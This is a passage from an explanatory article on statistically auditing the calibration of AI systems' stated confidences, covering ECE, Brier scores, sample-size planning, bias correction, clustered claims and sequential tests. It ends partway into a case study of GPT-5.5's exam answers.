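# Auditing the calibration of AI systems over many claims

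## Why one hedged claim cannot be checked but many can

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster gives to statements match how often those statements prove true. Meteorologists were tabulating it for rain forecasts by 1920, psychologists later measured it in human judgement, and researchers now use the same method on AI systems. An AI system may answer a question about medicine, law or next month's news and attach a probability to its answer, as a number or a word like "probably". To audit its calibration, researchers collect many of these answers, check which were true and compare the share that were true with the probabilities given.

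A single answer is not enough to check a system's calibration. If a system gives 90% confidence to the claim that two drugs do not interact, and the claim proves false, the outcome does not refute the 90%. A confidence of 90% allows for one false claim in ten, and this may be the one. A single outcome can refute a stated confidence only if the confidence was 100% and the claim proves false, or 0% and the claim proves true.

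The outcome is still evidence. If 90% of the claims to which this system gives 90% are true, the probability that a given one is false is 0.1. If only 60% are true, that probability is 0.4, so a false claim is four times as likely under the 60% hypothesis as under the 90% hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* explains that this ratio of likelihoods is a standard measure of how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. A ratio of four is only modest evidence. Someone who had put the chance of the 60% hypothesis at one in ten, and the rest on the 90% hypothesis, should now put it at about 31%, and someone who had put it at one in a hundred should move to about 4%. One false claim can't favour any hypothesis over the 90% hypothesis by more than a factor of ten, which is the ratio for the hypothesis that such claims are never true (1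 against 0.1). If the drug claim had proved true, the evidence would have favoured the 90% hypothesis over the 60% one by a factor of just 1.5 (0.9 against 0.6).

These factors multiply when the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one gives no information about the truth of another. If the system makes ten claims at 90% and six are true, the four false ones give a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 against the 90%. Each of the six true ones divides that by 1.5, leaving a net factor of about 22. With a hundred claims and sixty true, the net factor is about 33 trillion, even though each false claim contributes only a factor of four.

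Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) wrote in *Calibration of Probabilities* that if a person gives a probability of .7 to a proposition that turns out false, that in itself "does not invalidate the assessment". But if a judge gives .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, they wrote, something is wrong with the assessments. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out a practical consequence for testing AI forecasters in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Each question about the future has only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% from a poorly calibrated 60%.

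### The basic measures

A *claim* is a statement by a system that someone can later mark true or false, and it is *settled* once someone has established which. Its *stated confidence* is the probability the system assigns to it. For claim $i$ of $N$, let $p_i$ be the stated confidence and $y_i$ the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false.

A system is *calibrated* if, at every level of confidence $s$, the share of true claims equals $s$:

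$$P(y = 1 \mid p = s) = s$$

Of its claims at 80%, 80% are true; of its claims at 30%, 30% are. The simplest summary of a departure from this is the *calibration gap*, the average stated confidence minus the share of true claims:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. The difference matters to anyone who acts on the confidences, but Lichtenstein and colleagues noted that none of the calibration measures then in use distinguished the two.

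The gap also has a weakness, because overconfidence in one range can cancel underconfidence in another. A *reliability diagram* (or calibration curve) keeps the ranges apart. Lichtenstein and colleagues described how to make one. An auditor collects many confidences for items whose truth is known or soon will be, sorts them into bands such as .60 to .69, computes the share of true claims in each band, and plots that share against the band's average confidence. With confidence on the horizontal axis, a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, while overconfident bands fall below it and underconfident bands above. The dataset can be small. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920, with 123 rain forecasts in ten bands. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts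 of 40 to 49%, so those forecasts were a little low.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the size of the gap in each band, drops the sign, and averages over the bands with weights for the number of claims in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in band $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ their average confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ the share that are true. Silva Filho and colleagues work through a toy set of 30 predictions in five bands:

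| Confidence band | Claims | Average confidence | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| 20 to 40% | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| 40 to 60% | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | +0.24 |
| 60 to 80% | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | +0.48 |
| 80 to 100% | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

The ECE is about 0.19, but the signed gap over all 30 claims is only about 0.085 because the underconfident bands partly offset the overconfident ones. Most of the ECE comes from one band, where the average confidence was 77% but only two of the seven claims were true.

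ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bands. Wide bands average away differences within them, and narrow bands hold so few claims that chance dominates the result. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, object that the choice is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst fudge the result, on purpose or not. Their version of ECE weights each band by its width instead of its number of claims, so two studies can report different quantities under the name "ECE".

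### The Brier score and honest reporting

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau came at the problem from the side of incentives. Schemes for grading weather forecasts tempted forecasters to write down something other than what they expected, a habit that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called "playing the system". His remedy was to ask for probabilities and to score them by their squared distance from the outcome. In its modern form the *Brier score* is

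$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

and lower is better. A claim at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.

The score removes the temptation because it is a *proper scoring rule*, a rule whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. In symbols, if $q$ is the believed probability and $S(p,y)$ the penalty for reporting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, then for every possible report $p$

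$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,[S(p,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,[S(q,y)]$$

The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. With probability $q$ the claim is true and the penalty is $(1-p)^2$; with probability $1-q$ it is false and the penalty is $p^2$. So the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and $(p-q)^2$ is smallest at $p=q$, where it is zero. A forecaster who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

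Honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty because the distance is squared. If the penalty were the plain distance $|p-y|$, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting honestly and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. The logarithmic score is another proper rule, and the one most used in training neural networks. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the penalty is infinite for a claim at 100% that proves false.

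### Calibrated but uninformative

A good Brier score can come from two different virtues, and some algebra separates them. Group the claims so that all those in group $b$ share the same confidence $p_b$, and write $\bar{y}$ for the share of true claims overall. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b (p_b-\bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b (\bar{y}_b-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

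The derivation uses the identity from the proof above. Within a group, the average squared error is $(p_b-\bar{y}_b)^2$ plus the variance of the outcomes in that group, $\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)$. Averaging the within-group variances gives the total variance $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the resolution, which is the variance between groups. The equation is exact only if all confidences within a group are identical. With bands such as 60 to 69%, it holds approximately.

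Calibration error here measures the same fault as ECE but uses squares instead of absolute values. *Resolution* measures how far the confidences separate claims that prove true from claims that prove false. Outcome variance depends only on the set of claims, so no forecaster can change it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973 and called the calibration term "reliability". *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to proper scores in general and proves that being better informed improves resolution.

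Suppose two systems assess the same 100 claims, of which 60 are true. System A gives every claim a 60% probability of being true. System B gives 90% to 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are true. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but A's Brier score is 0.24 (60 claims with a penalty of 0.16 and 40 with a penalty of 0.36), while B's is 0.15. The whole difference is resolution, because the share of true claims in each of B's groups differs from the overall share by 0.3, and $0.3^2 = 0.09$.

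A hypothetical System C sorts the claims into the same two groups as B, but its probabilities for both are too close to 50%. It gives 80% where B gives 90%, and 40% where B gives 30%.

| System | Gap | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B: 90% on 50, 30% on 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
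| C: 80% on 50, 40% on 50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

C is miscalibrated in both groups even though its signed gap is zero, and it still beats the perfectly calibrated A by a wide margin. C is also easy to repair. Anyone with its reliability diagram can read 80% as 90% and 40% as 30%, which turns C into B. A can't be improved this way because its confidences are the same for true and false claims. Someone with time to double-check half of the claims could use the confidences from B or C, but not A, to choose which half.

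Brier knew that calibration alone did not make forecasts good. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who wrote 30% every time would have been calibrated but would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, worse than the 0.19 for the actual forecasts, which varied from day to day. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting ECE together with a proper score because a constant forecast equal to the overall share of true claims has an ECE of zero.

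In tests of real systems, too, the better-calibrated forecaster can have worse resolution, though the differences are less dramatic. Bosse and colleagues had several AI models forecast about 1,500 questions on events of late 2025 and split the Brier scores with this formula. GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), so it would have ranked higher on calibration alone, but its resolution was worse (0.067 against 0.076), and so was its overall score (0.155 against 0.149).

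### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the population of claims. The auditor writes down which claims the result is to be about, for example every factual answer that one version of a system gives to a clinic's patients in a month. How to read a confidence from words, and where to draw the bands, are decisions for this stage too, before there are results to favour one choice over another.

2. Record the confidences before anyone knows the outcomes. A confidence that someone adds or revises afterwards measures hindsight. If the system has changed in the meantime, it may also belong to a different system.

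3. Sample from the population by a rule that ignores the outcomes. A random draw does this. A folder of answers that users complained about does not, since people complain about errors.

4. Label each sampled claim true or false. The label may come from a person, an answer key or a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether another system's claims are correct. Labels can be wrong as well: when an expert rechecked 100 of the outcomes that Bosse and colleagues had established with AI agents, four were in error.

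5. Compare confidences with labels, using the gap, the reliability diagram, ECE and the Brier score with its parts.

The comparison has to allow for chance. If a calibrated system makes 100 independent claims at 80% confidence, the expected number of true claims is 80, but the actual number will vary. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues therefore ask whether the difference from 80 is larger than chance would explain. An audit of more claims can detect smaller differences.

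The statistician A. P. Dawid stated the sampling requirement precisely in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). In his example, a forecaster gives a probability each day that it will rain the next day. An evaluator picks a test set of days and compares the share of rainy days in it with the average forecast. The evaluator may pick the days in almost any way, as long as the decision to include a day depends only on what was known the day before. Otherwise the evaluator could pick only dry days and get a share of zero, whatever the forecasts had been.

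Using only a few questions can distort the results in a similar way, even if nobody intends it. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about studies that put a handful of questions to many people, because some questions are deceptive (are potatoes native to Ireland or to Bolivia?) and most people get them wrong. If a short list consists mostly of such questions, even a person who is generally well calibrated will look overconfident. Asking more people does not solve this, because a thousand answers to the same ten questions are not independent.

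### What the result licenses

If an audit finds that 90% of the claims made with 90% confidence are true, that supports a conclusion about the population of claims the auditor chose in the first step, but it does not give the probability that a particular claim is true. The UK Met Office once explained its rain forecasts this way, in a text that Silva Filho and colleagues quote. It said that an 80% forecast was not wrong if your garden stayed dry, but that over many days with that forecast, you would expect rain on about 80% of them.

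The obstacle to checking a single claim is the *reference class problem*. Any one claim belongs to many classes, and each class has its own share of true members. The claim about the two drugs is one of the system's claims at 90%, one of its medical claims at 90%, and one of its claims at 90% about drug interactions, and the three shares may differ. Narrowing the class until it fits the claim perfectly leaves only that claim, so there is no longer a meaningful share to measure. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the same problem for a person called Alice. It concludes that although we cannot measure her individual probability, we can measure the average outcome over a large enough class that includes her, and a model whose predictions for that class miss the average must be wrong. Such evidence can show that a system's confidences are faulty somewhere in a class,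 but it cannot certify any one of them.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that if a risk score is calibrated within each of two groups, the same score means the same thing in both only on average over the group. Writers on algorithmic fairness commonly argue that it means the same thing for a member of either group. The paper objects that this argument assumes without defence that these groups are the right ones for judging an individual.

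Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. It is serious for anyone who thinks each event has one true probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as predictions of a model and argues that on this view the problem is not really a problem. Dawid took a similar view in 1982. He doubted that anyone could pick out the days "identical in all relevant respects" to tomorrow, or that two forecasters would agree on the list. He considered it a merit of calibration that it requires only the forecasts and the outcomes. An auditor can stay neutral because the shares in the population are the same on either view.

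Dawid's main theorem explains why calibration has to be judged by outcomes. If a forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability and he learns each outcome before making the next forecast, he must give probability one to being calibrated in the long run, on every test set that meets the condition above. Even if 80% of daily temperatures exceeded values he had given them an even chance of exceeding, he would have to put it down to luck. Dawid saw this as an embarrassment for the theory of rational belief, since no sensible forecaster is that sure of himself. For an audit, it means that a forecaster's assurance that its probabilities are sound adds no information to the probabilities themselves.

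A finding about the population can still guide how someone treats the next claim. If the audit shows that 60% of the claims the system makes with 90% confidence are true, a pharmacist who meets another such claim, and knows nothing else relevant to it, does better to treat it as 60% likely to be true. Dawid mentions that this kind of correction is often suggested for poorly calibrated forecasters. It depends on the new claim coming from the population that the auditor sampled. If the claim is about drug interactions, and the pharmacist knows that the system does worse on those than on the rest of medicine, she has a reason to go below 60%.

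## How many claims an audit needs: a heart-attack risk model tested on 500 and 32,000 patients

A correction like the pharmacist's is only as reliable as the audit it is based on, and small audits overestimate calibration error. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) measured this overestimate in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, using records from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. Of the 40,830 patients in the data, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days.

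The researchers fitted two statistical models that use seven facts about a patient, including age, sex, blood pressure and heart rate, to estimate the probability that the patient will die within 30 days. Each estimate is a claim with a stated confidence, such as 12% that this patient will die, and the trial's records show whether the patient did. One model was fitted to data from 8,830 patients and the other to data from only 500 of those. The researchers then tested both models on the remaining 32,000 patients and on random subsets of them, the smallest with 500 patients. They repeated the procedure 100 times with new random splits.

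Their measure is the *integrated calibration index*, which is ECE with a smooth curve in place of the bands. It is the average absolute distance between the curve and the diagonal. The table gives averages over the 100 repeats, in percentage points. The last column shows the index minus an estimate of what chance added.

| Patients the model learned from | Patients in the check | Measured error | Corrected error |
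|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 500 | 32,000 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| 8,830 | 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| 8,830 | 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

In the most trustworthy checks, on 32,000 patients, the average error was about 1.6 points for the model trained on 500 patients and 0.4 points for the one trained on 8,830. When the better model was tested on only 500 patients, its measured error was 1.30 points, three times as large, although neither the model nor the population had changed. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a measured error of about 1.2 points on a sample of that size. The small check also hid most of the difference between the models, because the worse model's error was only 1.5 times the better one's, compared with 3.6 times in the full check.

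A single small check is less reliable than these averages suggest. For the better model, the standard error of the average over 100 checks of 500 patients was 0.08 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points across individual checks. A hospital that ran one check could easily have measured 0.5 or 2.1 points. At 7% mortality, 500 patients include only about 35 deaths, so a few more or fewer deaths make a large difference to the result.

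### Why a calibrated system does not score zero

ECE exaggerates the error because it ignores the sign. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system makes 50 claims at 80%. We expect 40 to be true, but 37 or 43 may well be true by chance. Over many audits, these shortfalls and surpluses would cancel out if their signs were kept, but ECE counts both 37 and 43 as an error of 6 percentage points.

The typical size of these deviations is the standard error of the share of true claims:

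$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 points. If the measured gap has a normal distribution around the true gap $e$, its absolute value has a *folded normal* distribution, because dropping the sign folds the negative side over onto the positive side. The mean of that distribution is

$$\mu = 2\sigma\,\varphi(z) + e\,\bigl[1 - 2\,\Phi(-z)\bigr], \qquad z = \frac{e}{\sigma}$$

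where $z$ is the true gap counted in standard errors, $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$, and $\Phi(-z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $-z$. If the true gap is zero, the second term disappears and the first becomes $2\sigma\,\varphi(0)$, or about $0.8\,\sigma$. This is the *noise floor*, the average score of a perfectly calibrated system. For 50 claims at 80% it is about 4.5 points.

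The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. If 77% of such claims are true, the true gap is 3 points and the expected measured gap is about 5.3. If 65% are true, the true gap is 15 points and the expected measured gap is 15.1, because chance almost never reverses the sign of a gap that large.

Averaging over several bands does not lower the floor, because every band contributes its own positive error. If a calibrated system makes 500 claims, spread evenly over ten bands from 0 to 100%, its expected ECE is again about 4.5 points. With twenty bands it rises to about 6.3, and with five it falls to about 3.2. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using a simulated image classifier built to be perfectly calibrated. They drew a million samples of 200 predictions each and computed ECE with the customary 15 bands, and the scores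 were systematically well above zero.

The signed calibration gap does not have this bias, so an auditor who only wants to know whether a system is overconfident overall can use it without correction. The squared calibration error in the Brier score's decomposition is also biased, but the bias is easy to correct. The expected square of a measured gap is $e^2+\sigma^2$, so the auditor can subtract an estimate of $\sigma^2$.

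### Correcting the bias

With absolute errors, the size of the bias depends on the true gap, which the auditor does not know. Sadatsafavi and colleagues studied two corrections. The *plug-in* method treats the measured gap as the true one, uses the formula to calculate how much a repeat audit would exaggerate it, and subtracts that amount. The *inversion* method solves for the true gap that would, on average, produce the measured one. If the measured gap is below the noise floor, no true gap fits, and the method gives zero.

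Here is what the two methods do to a single band of 50 claims at 80%, with gaps in percentage points:

| True claims out of 50 | Measured gap | Plug-in | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 37 | 6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 35 | 10 | 9.7 | 9.6 |

The plug-in method subtracts too little when the true gap is close to zero. The bias is largest when the true gap is exactly zero, but the method calculates the bias from the measured gap, which is usually further from zero, so its estimate of the bias is too small.

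Both methods can treat each point of the calibration curve separately or the curve as a whole. The corrected GUSTO-I figures come from *global inversion*, which shrinks the whole curve by a single factor. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, it cut the average measured error more than any other method did, by 52 to 66% depending on how the researchers smoothed the curve.

The benefit was smaller for miscalibrated models. Global inversion still reduced the bias, but the average distance between an individual estimate and the truth changed by only −7% to +10%. The correction stops estimates from being too high on average, but reducing the variation from one sample to the next requires more claims.

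The bias matters most in comparisons between groups of different sizes. If the 500 patients in the small GUSTO-I check had been an ethnic minority and the 32,000 the majority, the measured errors of 1.30 and 0.44 points would have suggested that the better model's error was three times as large for the minority, even though both samples came from the same population. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a published comparison in which the smallest racial or ethnic group was less than a tenth of the size of the largest. That difference alone makes the noise floor more than three times as high for the smallest group. The model may also really be worse for such a group, because its members are often scarce in the training data, but uncorrected figures can't show how much of the larger error comes from this and how much from the small sample.

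### Planning for a given precision

An auditor can work out the necessary number of claims beforehand. For the measured share to fall within a margin $d$ of the true share $p$ in 95% of audits, the audit needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent claims. For a share of 90% and a margin of 2 points, that is $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0004$, or about 864.

| True share | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
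|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 384 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 138 | 864 | 3,457 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of claims needed. That number applies to each stratum separately, so an auditor who wants this precision for six medical topics needs 864 claims at 90% from each, or 5,184 in all. If she samples at random from the whole population and one topic makes up 5% of it, she will have to label about 17,000 claims to get 864 on that topic, so she has a reason to sample each topic separately.

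Reliably detecting a 2-point error takes more claims than measuring a share to within 2 points. Suppose a system is right on only 88% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence. In an audit of 864 such claims, the measured share will be above 88% about half the time, and the shortfall from 90% will then not be statistically significant. Detecting the shortfall in 80% of audits takes about 1,850 claims.

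For confidences near 100%, an audit may find no false claims, and the calculation changes. If the failure rate is $r$, the probability that $n$ independent claims are all true is $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so an auditor who finds no failures in $n$ claims can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. To support a stated confidence of 99.9%, an audit needs about 3,000 claims if all of them are true, or about 4,700 if one is false.

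This test is hard to pass. A system whose claims at 99.9% confidence are true exactly 99.9% of the time would make 3,000 such claims without a failure in only about 5% of audits. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a real failure rate of about 0.02%. Passing can establish that a system is at least as reliable as its stated confidence, but failing is not evidence of overconfidence.

A shorter run without failures is weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A run of 520 trials without a failure is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it only slightly favours the lower rate. According to *The Verification Tax*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Wang, 2026), no method can detect a miscalibration as large as the error rate itself if the expected number of errors (claims times error rate) is below about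 1. An audit of a system that is wrong once in a thousand claims therefore needs at least about 1,000 claims to detect a miscalibration that large.

### When the auditor does not know where the errors are

The figure of 864 applies to claims that all have the same stated confidence. A reliability diagram takes far more claims, because it covers the whole range of confidence levels and the auditor usually doesn't know in advance where the deviations are or which way they go.

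Roelofs and colleagues simulated claims with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They made the share of claims that were true at each confidence level differ from that confidence by a known amount, and recorded how often a test based on ECE missed the error. They allowed the test to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where the system was calibrated. The test needed more than 10,000 claims to detect a calibration error of 2%, measured as a root mean square. With fewer than 500 claims, it reliably detected only errors above 10%.

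The audit needs this many claims partly because it uses ECE. In each of these simulations, the deviations had the same sign at every confidence level, and a root-mean-square error of 2% corresponded to a signed gap of about 1.8 points. With about 3,900 claims, a test of the signed gap would detect that in 80% of audits. An auditor who suspects general overconfidence is therefore better off testing the signed gap, although this test misses errors that cancel out.

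Better-chosen bands also help. Image classifiers often give most of their answers a confidence close to 100%, so bands of equal width leave one band crowded and the rest nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bands with equal numbers of claims. Their own method uses as many bands as possible while the share of true claims still rises from each band to the next. To test whether a better measure leads to better decisions, they used both standard ECE and their own version to choose among three methods of repairing the confidences of each of ten image classifiers. They compared these choices with one based on a curve fitted to the data. Standard ECE led to the same choice as the curve for three classifiers, and the new method did so for seven.

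Measuring calibration also takes more claims than measuring accuracy. Wang estimates that an evaluation on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions, can resolve calibration errors down to about 2.8 points, while the limit for accuracy is 0.6 points. The exact figures depend on an assumption about how quickly calibration error can change with confidence.

In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a system is 10 points overconfident when its confidence is between 80.0% and 80.1%, 10 points underconfident between 80.1% and 80.2%, and so on. The errors cancel out in a band from 80 to 90%, so the system looks calibrated, and bands narrow enough to separate the errors contain hardly any claims. A larger audit could reveal this pattern, but an audit of any size would miss a fast enough alternation.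 If the calibration curve can be any continuous function, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will, in the worst case, miss a large calibration error at least 95% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random in 5% of audits.

The theorem covers confidences that vary continuously, such as the probabilities a neural network computes for its possible answers. If a chatbot gives its confidence only in round numbers, there are no values between 80% and 85% where overconfidence and underconfidence could alternate undetected. The auditor can test each number separately, using the binomial distribution to calculate how many claims should be true, within a range, if the chatbot is calibrated.

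For continuous confidences, Lee and colleagues assume that the error changes smoothly, and they describe the degree of smoothness with a number $s$. For true-or-false claims, the smallest calibration error that any test can reliably detect then shrinks no faster than in proportion to

$$n^{-2s/(4s+1)}$$

With $s=1$, a small change in confidence can change the error by at most a proportional amount, and the expression becomes $n^{-2/5}$. To detect errors half as large, the auditor then needs about 5.7 times as many claims, compared with four times as many for a single confidence level. With $s=1/2$, which allows rougher curves, the factor is eight. This factor rises steeply with the number of possible answers if the auditor checks all their probabilities together, reaching about 90 for ten answers with $s=1$. The theorem shows how fast the required number of claims grows, but not how many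 claims the auditor needs to start with.

Lee and colleagues propose a test that reaches this rate. It calculates the squared gap in each band, subtracts the part expected from chance, and repeats the calculation with 2, 4, 8 and more bands to detect both broad and narrow deviations. For each number of bands, the alarm threshold comes from simulating a calibrated system with the same confidences. The thresholds are stricter than for a single test because running several tests makes a false alarm more likely.

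In their experiments, a lower ECE did not always mean a pass. After the same type of repair, one image classifier (VGG-19) had an ECE of 1.13% and passed, while another (ResNet 50) had an ECE of 0.62% and failed. ECE without a significance test is therefore a poor basis for ranking systems whose scores are this close. A pass means only that the test found no significant evidence of miscalibration in 8,000 predictions.

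### Claims from the same document or prompt

All these numbers depend on the claims being independent. In a real audit, many are not, because a system often makes several claims from one document or in answer to one prompt. If it misreads a medical record, every claim it draws from the misreading may be false, so checking ten such claims gives the auditor little more information than checking one.

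Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. For clusters of $m$ claims each, it is

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

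Here $\rho$ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Every claim counts in full if $\rho=0$, and each cluster counts as one claim if $\rho=1$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests with several questions about the same passage. These estimate the dependence from the data and range between the same two extremes.

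In a calibration audit, the correlation that matters is between the errors, the differences between outcome and stated confidence. If the system lowers its confidence to match a document's difficulty, its claims about that document may be false more often without adding to the calibration error.

Even a weak correlation substantially increases the number of claims needed when the clusters are large. With ten claims per document and $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so the auditor needs about 1,640 claims to get the precision of 864 independent ones. The correlation can be much stronger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people by name, measured an intraclass correlation of 0.258 with 20 outputs per prompt. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 outputs gave only the precision of 407 independent ones. Errors in factual claims may be more or less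 correlated than mentions of names.

The remedy is to take fewer claims from each document and use more documents. If $\rho=0.1$, a thousand claims from 100 documents are equivalent to about 526 independent claims, and a thousand from 500 documents to about 909. When two systems answer the same prompts, the difficulty of each prompt affects both, and *Who Gets Named* points out that the shared prompts make a comparison between the systems more precise.

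Dependence also raises the noise floor, because the standard error grows with the square root of the design effect. With a design effect of 1.9, the floor for 50 claims at 80% rises from 4.5 to about 6.2 points.

### Looking at the results while the audit is running

An audit of a system in use may go on for months, and the auditor will want to look at the results along the way. If she applies an ordinary significance test at every look and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm grows with each look. With a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate, ten evenly spaced looks raise the rate to about 19%. If she keeps looking indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, note that the usual calibration tests are valid only if the evaluator fixes the evaluation period in advance.

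Fixing the number of claims and testing once avoids the problem. An auditor who needs to look earlier can use tests based on *e-values*, which work like a bet against the system. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on claims that the system makes at 90%. He suspects that only 60% are true, so he arranges his bets to multiply his money by 4 whenever a claim is false (0.4/0.1) and by 2/3 whenever one is true (0.6/0.9). These are the likelihood ratios from the earlier drug example. If the 90% is right, the average multiplier is

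$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1$$

and he can't expect to gain. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that his money *ever* reaches 20 dollars to one in 20, however long he plays. The auditor can check his winnings after every claim and stop as soon as they reach 20 dollars, and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. Ten claims with six true, as in the earlier example, would bring him to about 22 dollars whatever their order, so they would be enough to end the audit.

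The guarantee against false alarms holds for any fair bet, but the power to detect an error depends on betting well. If 88% of the claims are true, this gambler will usually lose his money and the audit will miss the error. In practice, the auditor adjusts each bet based on the claims already settled. In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, tests of this kind had power competitive with existing tests that do not allow the auditor to look at the results early.

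Slow outcomes complicate the method because the gambler must place new bets before the old ones are settled. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that for forecasts more than one period ahead, multiplying the winnings together no longer gives the guarantee. The auditor can restore it by splitting the forecasts into separate sequences and changing the stopping rule, or by building a more cautious combined bet, though the combined bet can severely reduce the test's power.

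## Which claims to check and who grades them: an audit of GPT-5.5's exam answers

The sample sizes above assume that someone draws the claims at random and labels each one correctly. Labels are usually the expensive part of an audit, so auditors try to need fewer of them by choosing more carefully which claims to check or by having a second model do the checking. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested both ideas on answers to multiple-choice exams.

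The researchers used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images. Each model chose an option and gave the probability that its choice was correct. Because both exams have answer keys, the researchers could simulate an audit in which a person checks only some of the answers. They revealed the key for a sample, estimated the model's accuracy from that sample, and compared the estimate with the accuracy on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times for each sample size and sampling rule. Their main example was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose answers matched the MMLU-Pro key on 80.54% of the questions.

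### Sampling by confidence band

An auditor who checks the lowest-confidence answers first would find errors quickly but miss those made with high confidence. The error rate in her sample would also be far higher than the rate across all the answers.

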